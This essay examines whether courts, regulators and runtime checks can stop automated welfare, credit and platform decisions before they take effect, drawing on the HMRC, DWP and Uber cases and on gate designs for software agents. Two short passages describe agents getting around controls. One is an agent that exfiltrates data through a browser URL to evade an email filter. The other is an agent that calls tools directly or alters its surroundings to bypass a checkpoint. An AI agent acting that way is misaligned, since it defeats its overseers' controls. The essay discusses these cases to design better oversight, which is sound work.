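# Can Oversight From Outside an Automated System Bind Its Decisions in Real Time?

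## What it means for outside oversight to bind a decision

An automated decision system is software that wholly or mostly makes decisions about people. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, websites to confirm customers' identities, social media companies to remove posts, and governments to pick out benefit claims for investigation. Brookings' *Why AI is just automation* gives the example of a lender that replaces a banker's judgment with a creditworthiness score and a cutoff, so that a rule turns facts about an applicant into an outcome. Often a machine-learning program has found the rule in old data and nobody could write it out by hand, but it is still a rule. The software applies it faster, and to more people, than any office of clerks could.

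The operator of an automated system, the company or public body that runs it and acts on its results, usually answers to a court, regulator, auditor or ombudsman. People disagree about whether any of these overseers can still stop a wrong decision when software makes thousands of decisions, or can only find out about it later. Part of the disagreement is about what words mean, so an example helps.

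### A suspended benefit, step by step

Ruth Hale, an invented claimant, lives in Britain on a means-tested benefit paid every fourth Friday. On the Monday before a payment, the welfare agency's computer gathers her age, address, bank account, declared earnings, and a file from another department suggesting that she spent part of the spring abroad. A model, a program the agency trained on several years of old claims, each marked honest or fraudulent, compares her record with the patterns in those claims. It produces a score of 0.83, which the agency treats as the probability of fraud. Because this is above the threshold of 0.80 that a manager set some time ago, the system enters "suspend" in her file.

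The decision has not affected Ruth yet. It will take effect on Friday morning, when the payment run skips her and she cannot pay the rent. Anyone who wants to stop it, rather than undo it afterward, has to act before then.

The threshold is the least technical part of the chain. With the threshold at 0.90, Ruth gets her money. Setting it means choosing how many honest people the agency will cut off to catch a dishonest one, and being good at statistics gives nobody special authority over that choice.

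Real systems differ mostly in what happens between the automated result and its effect. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to the system's public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a high score sends the request to an employee, who decides before any money is paid and does not know that the model picked the case. When the employee approves the request, the median extra wait is one day. Staff rejected around 7,000 of these high-risk requests over three years, by the ministry's own count, reported in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. Michigan's automated system, by contrast, made roughly 48,000 fraud accusations against people on unemployment insurance without human intervention, according to PBS's *How algorithms to root out welfare fraud often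 punish the poor*.

In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, left no gap between result and effect when it used airline data to look for child benefit claimants who had moved abroad. The check produced no score, only a match between two sets of records. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that HMRC suspended payment as soon as it opened an enquiry, and sent a letter asking for proof of residence. When the checks resumed in March 2026, officials chose to give people a month to reply before any suspension.

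A pause for review makes it harder to say when a decision takes effect. *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (The Guardian, 2023) describes a process in which payment stops while a person reviews a high-scoring claim. The ministry can call the pause a step towards a decision, but for a claimant with no savings it is already a decision with an effect, even if the effect is short.

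People outside the system could step into Ruth's case at a good many points, and at very different speeds.

| Point in the case | Who could act, and how | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A legislature or regulator forbids the use of travel records | Years, all of them before Ruth claims |
| Model and score | An auditor tests the model on past claims | Months |
| Threshold | A court or regulator rules that 0.80 is too low | Months or years |
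| Result, before Friday | A separate program refuses the suspension | Milliseconds |
| Result, before Friday | A reviewer reads the file and overturns it | Minutes, plus the queue |
| After Friday | Ruth complains and the agency corrects itself | Weeks |
| After Friday | A tribunal hears her appeal | Eight or nine months |
| After Friday | A spending watchdog or regulator examines the whole scheme | About a year, often several |

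The figure in milliseconds comes from *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026). Fatmi built a checkpoint for software agents, which are programs that take actions such as issuing refunds by themselves. On a single workstation, the check took a median of about 2 milliseconds and less than 10 milliseconds in 95% of cases. It determines whether a written policy permits the action. It could not find out whether Ruth lives abroad, and Fatmi deliberately designed it not to judge whether the intention behind an action is correct.

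After Friday everything slows down. HMRC took two to four weeks to change its process after problems began to appear. Social security appeals that ended between April and June 2026 had taken an average of 37 weeks, according to the official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The average was 18 weeks at the start of 2013, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*. Most claimants who waited for a hearing and got one turned out to be right, with tribunals deciding 60% of those appeals in their favour. This doesn't mean that 60% of all benefit decisions are wrong, since people with hopeless cases presumably appeal less.

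Scrutiny of a whole scheme takes longer still. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 claimants during a pilot in 2024 and began its first full rollout in August 2025. The Public Accounts Committee notes that a committee of MPs criticised HMRC's approach as cavalier that November, and the watchdog's full report came out the following June. The DWP has used its advances model since around 2022, according to Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*. In August 2026, IMA (2026), the body that protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported that officials had shown it classified material and satisfied it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model.

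### Three meanings of "external"

Oversight can be external by institution, because a different body does it; by architecture, because it runs outside the system that produces the decision; or by time, because it happens before or after the decision, usually after. People switch between these meanings without noticing, even though oversight can be external in one sense and not in another.

Suppose a regulator rules that no agency may stop a benefit without 28 days' notice, and the agency's programmers write the rule into the payment software. The rule comes from an outside institution, but it runs inside the system at the moment of decision. *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, in Communications of the ACM, argues for arrangements like this, in which regulators, lawyers and ethicists define the rules and engineers embed them so that the system cannot break them. The proposal is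 mainly for routine compliance work such as fraud detection, and leaves aside high-stakes matters such as criminal justice and medical coverage. Ruth's case doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it involved fraud detection but had high-stakes results.

When an operator audits its own system, the audit is external to the decisions only in that it comes after them. In July 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It found that the model referred people in some age groups more often than the comparison group, although those referrals were less often correct. The department promised to retrain the model. It had run the model, examined it and judged that it could stay in use. Anyone whose request the model wrongly held up in April 2024 had waited fifteen months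 for that finding. An earlier internal analysis became public through a freedom of information request from the Public Law Project, a legal charity, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

Fatmi's checkpoint is an example of the architectural sense alone. It is designed as a separate program that every action must pass through before going ahead. But the design doesn't specify who writes the policies. Ruth's agency could buy the program, install it and write every rule, so the check would be separate from the model but entirely within the agency.

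Even the architectural boundary depends partly on where someone draws it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of an automated production line with human quality control at the end. Managers can describe it as a machine with an inspector outside it or as one system that includes a person, and the line works the same way under either description. Similarly, the DWP employee who decides on advances is outside the model but inside the ministry. Readers therefore learn very little from the statement that a system "has external oversight" unless they also know what the oversight is external to.

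### Binding, influencing and repairing

Outside oversight binds a decision if it can prevent or change the decision before it takes effect, whether or not the operator agrees at that moment. A judge who orders the agency on Wednesday to keep paying Ruth binds the agency's decision. So does a payment program that blocks every suspension without 28 days' notice, provided the agency cannot disable the block that week. This holds even if the agency accepted the program years ago, because it cannot overrule the program now.

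Influence does not bind a decision, because the operator can still choose whether to go ahead. After calls from claimants rose and stories appeared in the press in October 2025, HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month. Such pressure can achieve more than many legal powers, but HMRC could have carried on. Repair, however generous, comes too late to bind a decision. HMRC restored payments, apologised, and by April 2026 had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, but the suspensions had already taken effect.

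Arguments about binding oversight often involve gates, monitors and after-the-fact oversight. A gate checks every decision before it takes effect and can block it. A monitor is a program that observes a system's actions as they happen. Suppose a monitor detects on Monday night that suspensions in Ruth's town have tripled, and sends an email that an inspector opens the following week. The monitor hasn't stopped any suspensions, and it becomes a gate only if it can also hold them back. After-the-fact oversight covers audit, explanation, appeal, compensation and penalty, all of which start once the decision has taken effect. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for operational measures that act before or during a decision, and "oversight" for review afterwards and for policy. They criticize laws and standards for confusing the two, and add that oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately needs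 some form of control.

In HMRC's 2024 child benefit pilot, experienced staff checked each match from Home Office travel data against payroll tax records before any payment was suspended. Where they found continuing employment in Britain, they dropped the case, which removed 12% of matches. For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. Managers made this decision at operational level, and HMRC had no duty to tell the Home Office or the cross-government board that had approved the rollout. More than 8,000 eligible claimants then had their payments suspended without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. The payroll check had prevented wrong suspensions during the pilot, but it did not bind HMRC, which could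 move it when staff ran short.

### Where the disagreement lies

The practical question raises a deeper one about legitimacy, which Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, describe as the question of why some people may hold power over others at all, separate from whether they use it fairly or accurately. This question is especially pressing in credit, identity, speech and welfare because people often cannot opt out. They need the loan, the proof of identity, the audience or the money, and someone they did not choose decides whether they get it.

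One view is that oversight outside the execution path can only monitor actions and respond to them. Fatmi and ISACA's *The AI Intervention Layer* both argue that logs and audits provide evidence of what happened. On this view, only a check in the path itself can block an action.

Defenders of the law reply that it already binds automated decisions from outside, because it sets in advance which systems may run and on what conditions. They argue that an operator facing sanctions or a ban will build those conditions into each decision. Even Sawaf (2026), a severe critic of current regulation, calls the powers to sanction and ban "not trivial" in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*.

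Sawaf holds that an independent check can come before a decision takes effect, and proposes a "judgment layer" that works with the system while it runs but is structurally outside it. The layer's own rulings would be open to inspection.

These views part on five points:

- Which rules a gate can check in advance. A program can easily test for 28 days' notice and can hardly test for proportionality, and there are rules that no gate could enforce at any speed.
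- Whether anyone can enforce fairness between groups one decision at a time, when Ruth's suspension taken alone reveals nothing about how the agency treats foreigners or the young.
- Whether a human reviewer with a long queue stops errors, or approves most of what arrives.
- Whether an explanation and the arrears are enough for Ruth if they reach her 37 weeks later.
- When stopping something in advance is itself the wrong. A gate that holds back a suspension protects Ruth, while one that holds back a post silences a person who may have broken no rule.

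## The view that oversight outside execution can only watch and respond

Many engineers who build software agents think most of the people who could intervene in Ruth Hale's case come too late to govern anything, because auditors, tribunals and spending watchdogs study decisions that have already taken effect. On this view, governing a system requires controlling the step at which it acts, so the rules belong in the mechanism that stops the payment.

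On this view, only a gate, meaning a check that every action must pass, can govern the system. The argument is that software acts faster than people can review it, some of its effects can't be undone, and a log shows what happened but can't prevent it.

### Speed and effects that nobody can undo

Fatmi, who built the Faramesh checkpoint for software agents, argues that approvals and audits are designed for rare requests that somebody can review one at a time, whereas agents propose actions constantly and string them into long plans. Watson writes in *Action Architecture Still Stops Short of the Physics* that an agent can make a decision and change something irreversibly in about ten microseconds, and that thousands more decisions will have gone through before any human process starts. He wants people to set the conditions in advance and have a tiny, unalterable program allow or block each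 action as it happens.

Watson gives no measurement for the ten microseconds, and the figure isn't a deadline. When an action has to wait for a check, the check can take as long as the operator allows. A ten-microsecond deadline would also rule out Faramesh, whose median check takes more than 200 times as long. Faramesh can return "defer" as well as "permit" or "deny", and a deferred action can wait for a person's approval. HMRC could match travel records instantly and still give the families a month to reply, as officials eventually did.

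The argument is stronger when it is about volume rather than speed. Ruth's file takes minutes to read and there are four days until Friday, so speed is no obstacle in her case. But if the agency had 50,000 such files, a dozen reviewers could not read them all in time. A program could check them all, but only against rules that a program can test.

Fatmi explains irreversibility by contrasting inference with execution. The agency can ignore a score, which is only information, but software that has issued a refund or revoked somebody's access has changed the world. The point is, if anything, stronger for welfare than for the cloud servers and software deployments that engineers usually have in mind. An engineer can often restore yesterday's version of a server, but sending Ruth her arrears doesn't undo the rent payment she has already missed.

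### Why a log cannot refuse

According to Fatmi, monitoring tools record the effects of actions that have already happened, so nobody can use a log to refuse an action. Nor can a log make the system refuse actions by default when something breaks. Fatmi adds that ordinary logs are poor evidence even afterwards, because they don't preserve the exact request and the circumstances in which the system allowed it. An investigator therefore can't reliably work out whether a different policy would have blocked the request.

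*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that a program which only reads the record after each step can't satisfy a law that requires prevention.

Suppose Ruth's agency installed Faramesh. Its software proposes to suspend her claim. Faramesh first rewrites the proposal in a standard form, so that "suspend", "pause award" and "stop payment" all count as the same action. Then it evaluates that action, *A*, against the policies in force, *P*, and the relevant facts, *S*:

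B(*A*, *P*, *S*) ∈ {permit, defer, deny}

The suspension goes ahead only if the answer is "permit". In that case Faramesh issues a signed token for this one action, which the payment system requires before it acts. If Faramesh crashes or can't find the policy, the suspension doesn't happen.

In Fatmi's tests, 10,000 attempts to skip the checkpoint and call a tool directly all failed, as did 10,000 attempts to reuse an old token for something new. These good results assume that the software that carries out actions honours the tokens, and that no privileged human operator interferes, which the design does not prevent. An official with an administrator's password could still stop Ruth's payment by hand. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes a similar weakness involving the agents themselves, since one that can write and run code might call its tools directly or alter its own surroundings.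 The checkpoint is useful only on the assumption that the system has been built so that nothing gets around it.

*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) argues that a check beforehand is not enough, and that the decision and the change it causes should form a single step. In Ruth's case, suppose the gate approves her suspension on Monday and her payslips arrive on Wednesday. If the payment run acts on Monday's decision on Friday, she loses the money even though the gate worked as intended.

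Tribunals can't rule within days, but they do alter outcomes, and in social security they rule for the claimant more often than not. Some versions of the argument therefore claim too much. *Designing Accountability* (Startari, 2025) holds that appeals outside the execution pipeline "fail to alter outcomes". Its examples are rejected university applicants and bank customers with reduced credit limits, who find that nobody can tell them who made the decision or why. That is a real problem, and when a decision is irreversible and affects people's rights, Startari would require a named person to make it and give reasons.

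*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) takes a more careful position, recommending a check at the moment of action only when the event is visible beforehand, the rule is definite enough, the interruption is tolerable, and later review would come too late. The last condition implies that later review is sometimes soon enough.

### Supervised and governed execution

The most useful terms for this view come from *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026), which distinguishes supervised from governed execution. Under supervised execution, an organisation has policies, schedules reviews, collects logs and checks whether the system's output is acceptable. Under governed execution, the system cannot go ahead until it has met certain conditions, including any review. Seck, an independent researcher, compares this to the difference between a person who may override a result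 and one whose agreement the system needs.

A reviewer who looks through the agency's suspensions when she has time is supervising. If no suspension can enter the payment run until she signs it, she is part of governed execution. The distinction doesn't depend on software, since she could sign on paper. The payroll check in HMRC's 2024 pilot was governed execution by clerks while HMRC kept it at the start of the process.

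Seck built a system along these lines. It divides a decision into separate steps, such as gathering evidence, checking rules and challenging the conclusion, and a final step determines how much human review the case needs. He tested it on eleven appeals against a health insurer's refusal to authorise treatment, alongside two standard ways of prompting a language model. He reports ten correct answers for his system and six and five for the others, but his case-by-case marks add up to nine, five and four. Seck gives more weight to how the errors were handled than to accuracy. His system sent both of its wrong answers to a human before they could take effect, while the other two flagged none of theirs.

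That's weaker evidence than it looks. By the same scoring, the system held back seven of the eleven cases, and someone who picked seven at random would have caught both errors 38% of the time. Seck's prompts also gave the rival systems four verdicts to choose from and, it seems, no way to ask for a reviewer, so they couldn't have flagged their mistakes. The test shows that such a system can run, but it would take far more than eleven appeals to establish whether it can pick the right cases to hold back. Seck accepts the same limit for his accuracy figures.

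### McCann's two boundaries

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) offers the most developed theory of why oversight from outside execution falls short. It argues that every system that acts in the world has two boundaries. One encloses everything the system can do, given its programming language, tools and connections, and the other encloses everything its rules and checks cover. Different teams usually draw them at different times, so the two boundaries rarely match.

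Where the boundaries overlap, a rule covers something the system can do. Anything the system can do that no rule covers is a risk, and McCann calls a rule about something the system can't do governance theatre. In his example, an agent can send emails, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks outgoing emails for sensitive information, but the agent puts the information into a web address and opens it in the browser, which the filter doesn't watch. The filter also searches email subject lines for credit card numbers, which the agent has no way to obtain.

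Ruth's agency could easily make the same mistake. It might install a rule requiring 28 days' notice before any suspension. But if the software can also reduce an award to zero, or mark a bank account as unverified so that the payment bounces, it can leave Ruth without money without suspending anything. The agency might also have a strict policy on voice recordings even though its system handles no calls.

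McCann thinks adding more filters and audits mostly makes this worse, because each addition covers a little more of the risk and adds to the theatre. He says observation supports this, but he gives no data. He also doubts that training a model to behave well is enough, since training makes a bad action less likely but doesn't remove the model's ability to perform it.

His case against monitoring includes some arithmetic. If a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which a system can act, the chance that at least one of *n* independent actions escapes it is

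1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. The sum is right, but it assumes that every action has its own 1% chance of taking an unwatched route. An agent improvising with dozens of tools might behave roughly like that. A benefits computer that can stop payments in only one way does not, because the monitor either covers that route or misses it completely. The formula is also no kinder to gates. Fatmi measured coverage of 99.93% for Faramesh in normal running, and put the shortfall down to faults and malformed requests that his tests introduced on purpose. Taken at face value, that figure would give about a 50% chance of an escape in 1,000 actions.

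McCann also counts a monitor that can block actions as a gate, so the claim that monitors can't prevent anything is true by definition. That leaves open the more interesting question of who can get the power to block.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

McCann says the gap between the two boundaries is a mathematical consequence of how computers work, relying on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. One such property is "never suspends a benefit without notice", which some programs have and others don't. Rice proved that for any property of this kind, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always finish with a correct answer about whether the program has the property.

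The proof works by turning one question into another. Imagine a checker that could read any program and say whether it would ever wrongly suspend a benefit. Take any program *M* with an input *w*, and write a new program that runs *M* on *w* without touching anything else and then, if *M* finishes, wrongly suspends a benefit. Then:

the new program is safe ⇔ *M* never finishes on *w*

The checker could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

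Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still unproved when he published in November 2026, so nobody could certify the program, even though anyone can read its code in a minute.

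McCann's remedy is to separate computation from effect instead of trying to predict what programs will do. A program can't act directly. It can only issue a directive, a structured request such as "suspend claim 4471, requested by the fraud module". A single boundary receives every directive, checks whether the requester has permission, and performs the action or refuses. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this check, because the boundary examines a short piece of data and doesn't have to predict what the program will do next. McCann calls the result "coterminous governance", in which the boundary covers everything the system can do without limiting what its programs can compute.

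This is a good design, but the mathematical argument doesn't support the larger claim here. Rice's theorem rules out predicting behaviour from arbitrary code, but not checking a declared action just before it happens, whoever does the checking. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) unintentionally illustrates the difference when it cites "This agent stays within its refund limit" as a property that no analysis can settle for every program. That is true for someone who has only the code. But when the agent asks to refund £60 and the limit is £50, the check only requires comparing two numbers. Pérez-Acle likewise lists interception at runtime among the methods that his impossibility result doesn't cover.

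McCann sometimes claims more than Rice's theorem supports. He writes that no content filter can determine in general whether an output breaks a rule about its meaning. A few pages later he accepts that filters avoid the theorem by examining one output at a time, and argues instead that they fail because nobody can specify "harmful" precisely enough. That objection is serious, but it applies equally to a gate that has to enforce "proportionate".

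The theorem also matters less for a system like Ruth's than for a general-purpose agent. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% broke a simple safety rule. Among the programs whose behaviour he could determine, running each one for 128 steps caught all the ones that broke the rule. The hard cases are programs written to defeat the checker. A benefits system can only pay, suspend or refer, so a gate needs to recognise only those few actions. A gate that recognises an action may still be unable to enforce every rule about it, a limit that the computer scientists Fred Schneider and David Basin have studied.

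The boundary has unusually strong support. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann (2026) reports 454 theorems checked by Rocq, a program for verifying proofs. The central theorem is that no program run through the boundary can cause an effect before a governance check. It doesn't address whether the rule behind the check makes sense. Because the proofs describe a model of the software, McCann compared the model with the running system by giving both random inputs. The 188th input exposed a bug in the handling of permissions that ordinary tests had missed. After he fixed it, the two agreed on more than 70,000 random sequences.

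### Who owns the gate

Even if the engineers are right that only a gate can stop Ruth's suspension before Friday, it doesn't follow that the agency must own the gate. The argument shows that oversight can't prevent an effect that has already happened, but it leaves open whether an outside institution could run a check beforehand.

The engineers' own designs allow for this. Fatmi allows Faramesh to run inside the agent's software, beside it on the same machine, as a separate proxy, or as a hosted service, and says the rules of authorisation are the same in each case. An Internet-Draft filed with the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, goes further by describing an "external admission boundary", which exists when an action depends on permission issued from outside. Internet-Drafts are working documents with no official standing, and this version was due to expire on 17 November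 2026, but it shows that a check can sit in the path of execution without belonging to the operator. A separate difficulty is that an independent body might be too slow or too poorly informed to run such a check well.

In practice the operator usually writes the rules. McCann's company, Mashin, has its own programming language, and mashin's *Key Concepts* explains that each program contains a section listing what it may do, what it may not do and what needs approval. The software enforces the list strictly, but whoever writes the program also writes the list. If the agency writes the program, the list restricts the software but not the agency, which is the party Ruth has a dispute with. HMRC's payroll check failed in this way, because managers moved it, not because a rogue program got around it. Faramesh offers no defence against that, since Fatmi leaves out privileged human operators such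 as those managers.

McCann and Fatmi both have products to sell. mashin's *Intelligence that acts within boundaries* uses the 454 theorems to advertise an app, a server and a command-line tool, and Fatmi introduces himself in *Why we built Faramesh* as the product's founder. This doesn't make a machine-checked proof any less correct, but it probably helps explain why both treat the operator as the customer who needs protection from its software, and spend little time on people who need protection from the operator. Their commercial interests also differ. McCann says that builders must design proper governance into a system from the start and that nobody can add it later as an extra layer, which is what Fatmi sells. For an agency whose payments all pass through one payment system, Fatmi's claim looks more plausible, because a gate there would catch every stopped payment, whatever the rest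 of the software looked like.

Even a perfect gate would miss much of what people complain about in credit and welfare. McCann limits his theory to actions and sets aside the quality of a model's outputs, including bias and fairness. The DWP's advances model referred people in some age groups too often, but it was authorized to request each referral, so McCann's boundary would have let them through.

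He acknowledges that a system with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy", and he leaves accountability and legitimacy to other methods. A gate that enforces the agency's fraud threshold will confirm that Ruth's score is above it and stop her money. If the rules of Michigan's unemployment system had authorised it to accuse people on the grounds it used, such a gate would have approved every accusation.

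## The view that law binds automated decisions from outside

Even if a gate restrains an agency's software, something else has to restrain the agency. Many lawyers and regulators would rely on the law. They think the law doesn't need to be in the path of execution, because it binds the people who decide what the software may do.

Suppose Parliament had passed a law that nobody may lose a benefit because of a computer's score alone. Whoever planned the system that scores Ruth Hale would have had to pay for reviewers or give up the idea. Ruth would not need to go to court, because the agency would never have built a system that suspends benefits by itself. The law would also apply to 50,000 files as easily as to one.

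When the law leads a company not to build a system, it leaves little evidence, because newspapers don't report on systems that were never built. The famous cases are therefore nearly all ones where the law failed. This is a fair point in the law's favour, but it also makes it hard to test the claim that the law prevents such systems.

Some operators will ignore the rule. A regulator can then fine them, which should worry the others, and a court can order them to switch the whole system off.

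### What Article 22 forbids

The main European rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the rule to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive extended the restriction to other decisions.

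Article 22 covers a decision about a person if it rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, and the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. The article still applies if a reviewer approves every score. Splitting the work between companies doesn't always avoid it either. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau's score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

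If Ruth lived in Utrecht, Article 22 would cover her suspension. The agency could then defend it only under one of the article's three exceptions, which allow an automated decision when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. An operator that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

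Welfare agencies don't usually have contracts with claimants, so the exception that matters for them is authorisation by law. Leaving this exception open is odd, because the state that wants to run the system also writes the law. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but parliament could still have authorised what happened to a Dutch claimant in Ruth's position.

The article's opening words give people "the right not to be subject to" such decisions, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether this creates a prohibition or only a right that people must invoke. The two readings differ mainly in when they take effect. Ruth can't invoke a right until she knows about the suspension, and she may not know until the payment fails. Under a prohibition, the agency breaks the law whether or not she notices, and should have built a different system. Europe's data protection authorities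 interpreted the article as a prohibition in their 2017 guidelines. The Court of Justice has since confirmed that interpretation, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

### The Commission's attempt to rewrite it

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* as a package meant to cut businesses' compliance costs. The draft no longer worded the article as a right and instead listed when an operator may rely on software alone. It also allowed automation to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

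The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, with exceptions, rather than replace it with a list of permitted cases. In a press release, they asked for clarification to make the changes "meaningful and legally sound" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

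National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, mostly pulled back from the redesign. Their first draft reply appeared to remove the redesign, a change that the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The second draft came in April, and an explanatory note, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition and its status as a right but accepts the Commission's point about contracts.

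That concession could matter a good deal. A bank with loan officers can hardly claim today that it needs software to decide alone, because its officers could do the work, but under the April text it could at least make that argument. An applicant would keep the right to human intervention, though she would normally use it after the refusal.

The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White expects talks with the European Parliament to follow. Parliament may take some time. *Ranking*, a survey by the privacy group noyb of how members want to change the privacy rules, covers more than 1,000 amendments. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that divisions within the largest party group had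 paused Parliament's own negotiations. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree.

### Britain and California

Ruth lives in Britain, which has instead loosened its restrictions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Operators may now leave significant decisions to software if they offer safeguards, and the old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists the safeguards in Article 22C: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome.

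All of these are useful, but none has to come before the decision takes effect. Ruth's agency could skip her payment on Friday, write to her the same day, and assign a person to her case the following week. Under the EU's default, the agency needs a legal basis before it can automate the suspension, whereas under the British default it needs a procedure for dealing with her complaint.

The British safeguards also stop applying once a person has meaningful involvement in the decision. Huq argues that judge-made law covers part of this gap through the duty to inquire, which comes from a 1970s dispute between the education secretary and the council in Tameside. The council wanted to keep its grammar schools. The education secretary ordered it to go ahead with comprehensive schools because he doubted that it could select pupils in time when teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He lost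 because he hadn't found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

Huq thinks an official who relies heavily on a program's recommendation must ask whether the program is suitable and reliable. This duty would be valuable, particularly for agencies that buy a model and never look at its error rates. But the standard is low, because courts intervene only when no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. A claimant also usually has to bring the case after the decision.

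California's rules apply from 1 January 2027. They bind businesses rather than government agencies, so they wouldn't help a Californian claimant in Ruth's position. They do cover decisions about loans, housing and jobs. A business that uses software to replace or substantially replace human judgement must tell people beforehand and generally let them opt out.

An opt-out lets a person keep software from deciding her case, which neither European regime allows as directly. But the Californian rules let a business withhold the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who has authority to overturn the result. The business can therefore often choose whether its customers can object before the decision or only after it. Many businesses will presumably choose to offer the appeal, since an appeal costs money only when somebody brings one.

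### The Uber drivers

The biggest test of Article 22 so far concerns Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software to track how its drivers drove and how customers rated them. When the software flagged a driver for suspected fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority. "There was no human assessment here," the AP wrote in its announcement, which *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes at length.

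The suspected frauds were fairly ordinary. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, mentions drivers who supposedly took detours to inflate the fare or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. A human reviewer might have wanted to know whether roadworks explained a detour.

A group of 171 French Uber drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. It filed a complaint with the French regulator, CNIL, in 2020 and added to it in 2021, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the case went to the Dutch regulator, the AP, which began investigating in April 2021, according to a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing on an earlier fine. The complaint first led to a fine of €10 million in 2023 for failing to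 inform drivers, and then to one of €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States.

On 21 August 2026, the AP announced its decision on the deactivations, fining Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the prohibition on fully automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". The AP's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (EDPB), reports that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed. No court has yet given a final ruling.

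Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber also says that it abandoned the practices years ago and now has human review and a way to dispute suspensions. But Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports Uber as saying that it *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That wording suggests that it once did, contrary to what it told Reuters. The appeal will have to settle which account is correct.

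The fine may be less excessive than it sounds at about €6.5 million for each of the 126 drivers. That count covers only one year and one ground for suspension, and the AP hasn't published how many drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. Even a brief suspension can also harm a driver whose rent falls due during it.

This case gives a lot of support to the engineers who want gates. Article 22 was in force for almost the whole period and its meaning was reasonably clear, but it didn't prevent any of the automated account deactivations for which the AP fined Uber. The drivers waited six years from the complaint to the fine, which goes to the Dutch state. For compensation, they will have to rely on something like the class action that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing.

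Defenders of the law can point out that a gate owned by Uber would have let every deactivation through, since Uber's own rules authorised them. The demand for a human in the process had to come from somebody with authority over Uber. The practice did end, but the fine came four years too late to have ended it. The investigation may have done so, but drivers were also suing Uber in Amsterdam at the time, and the company may have had commercial reasons, so it's hard to know how much the law contributed.

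### When a fine deters

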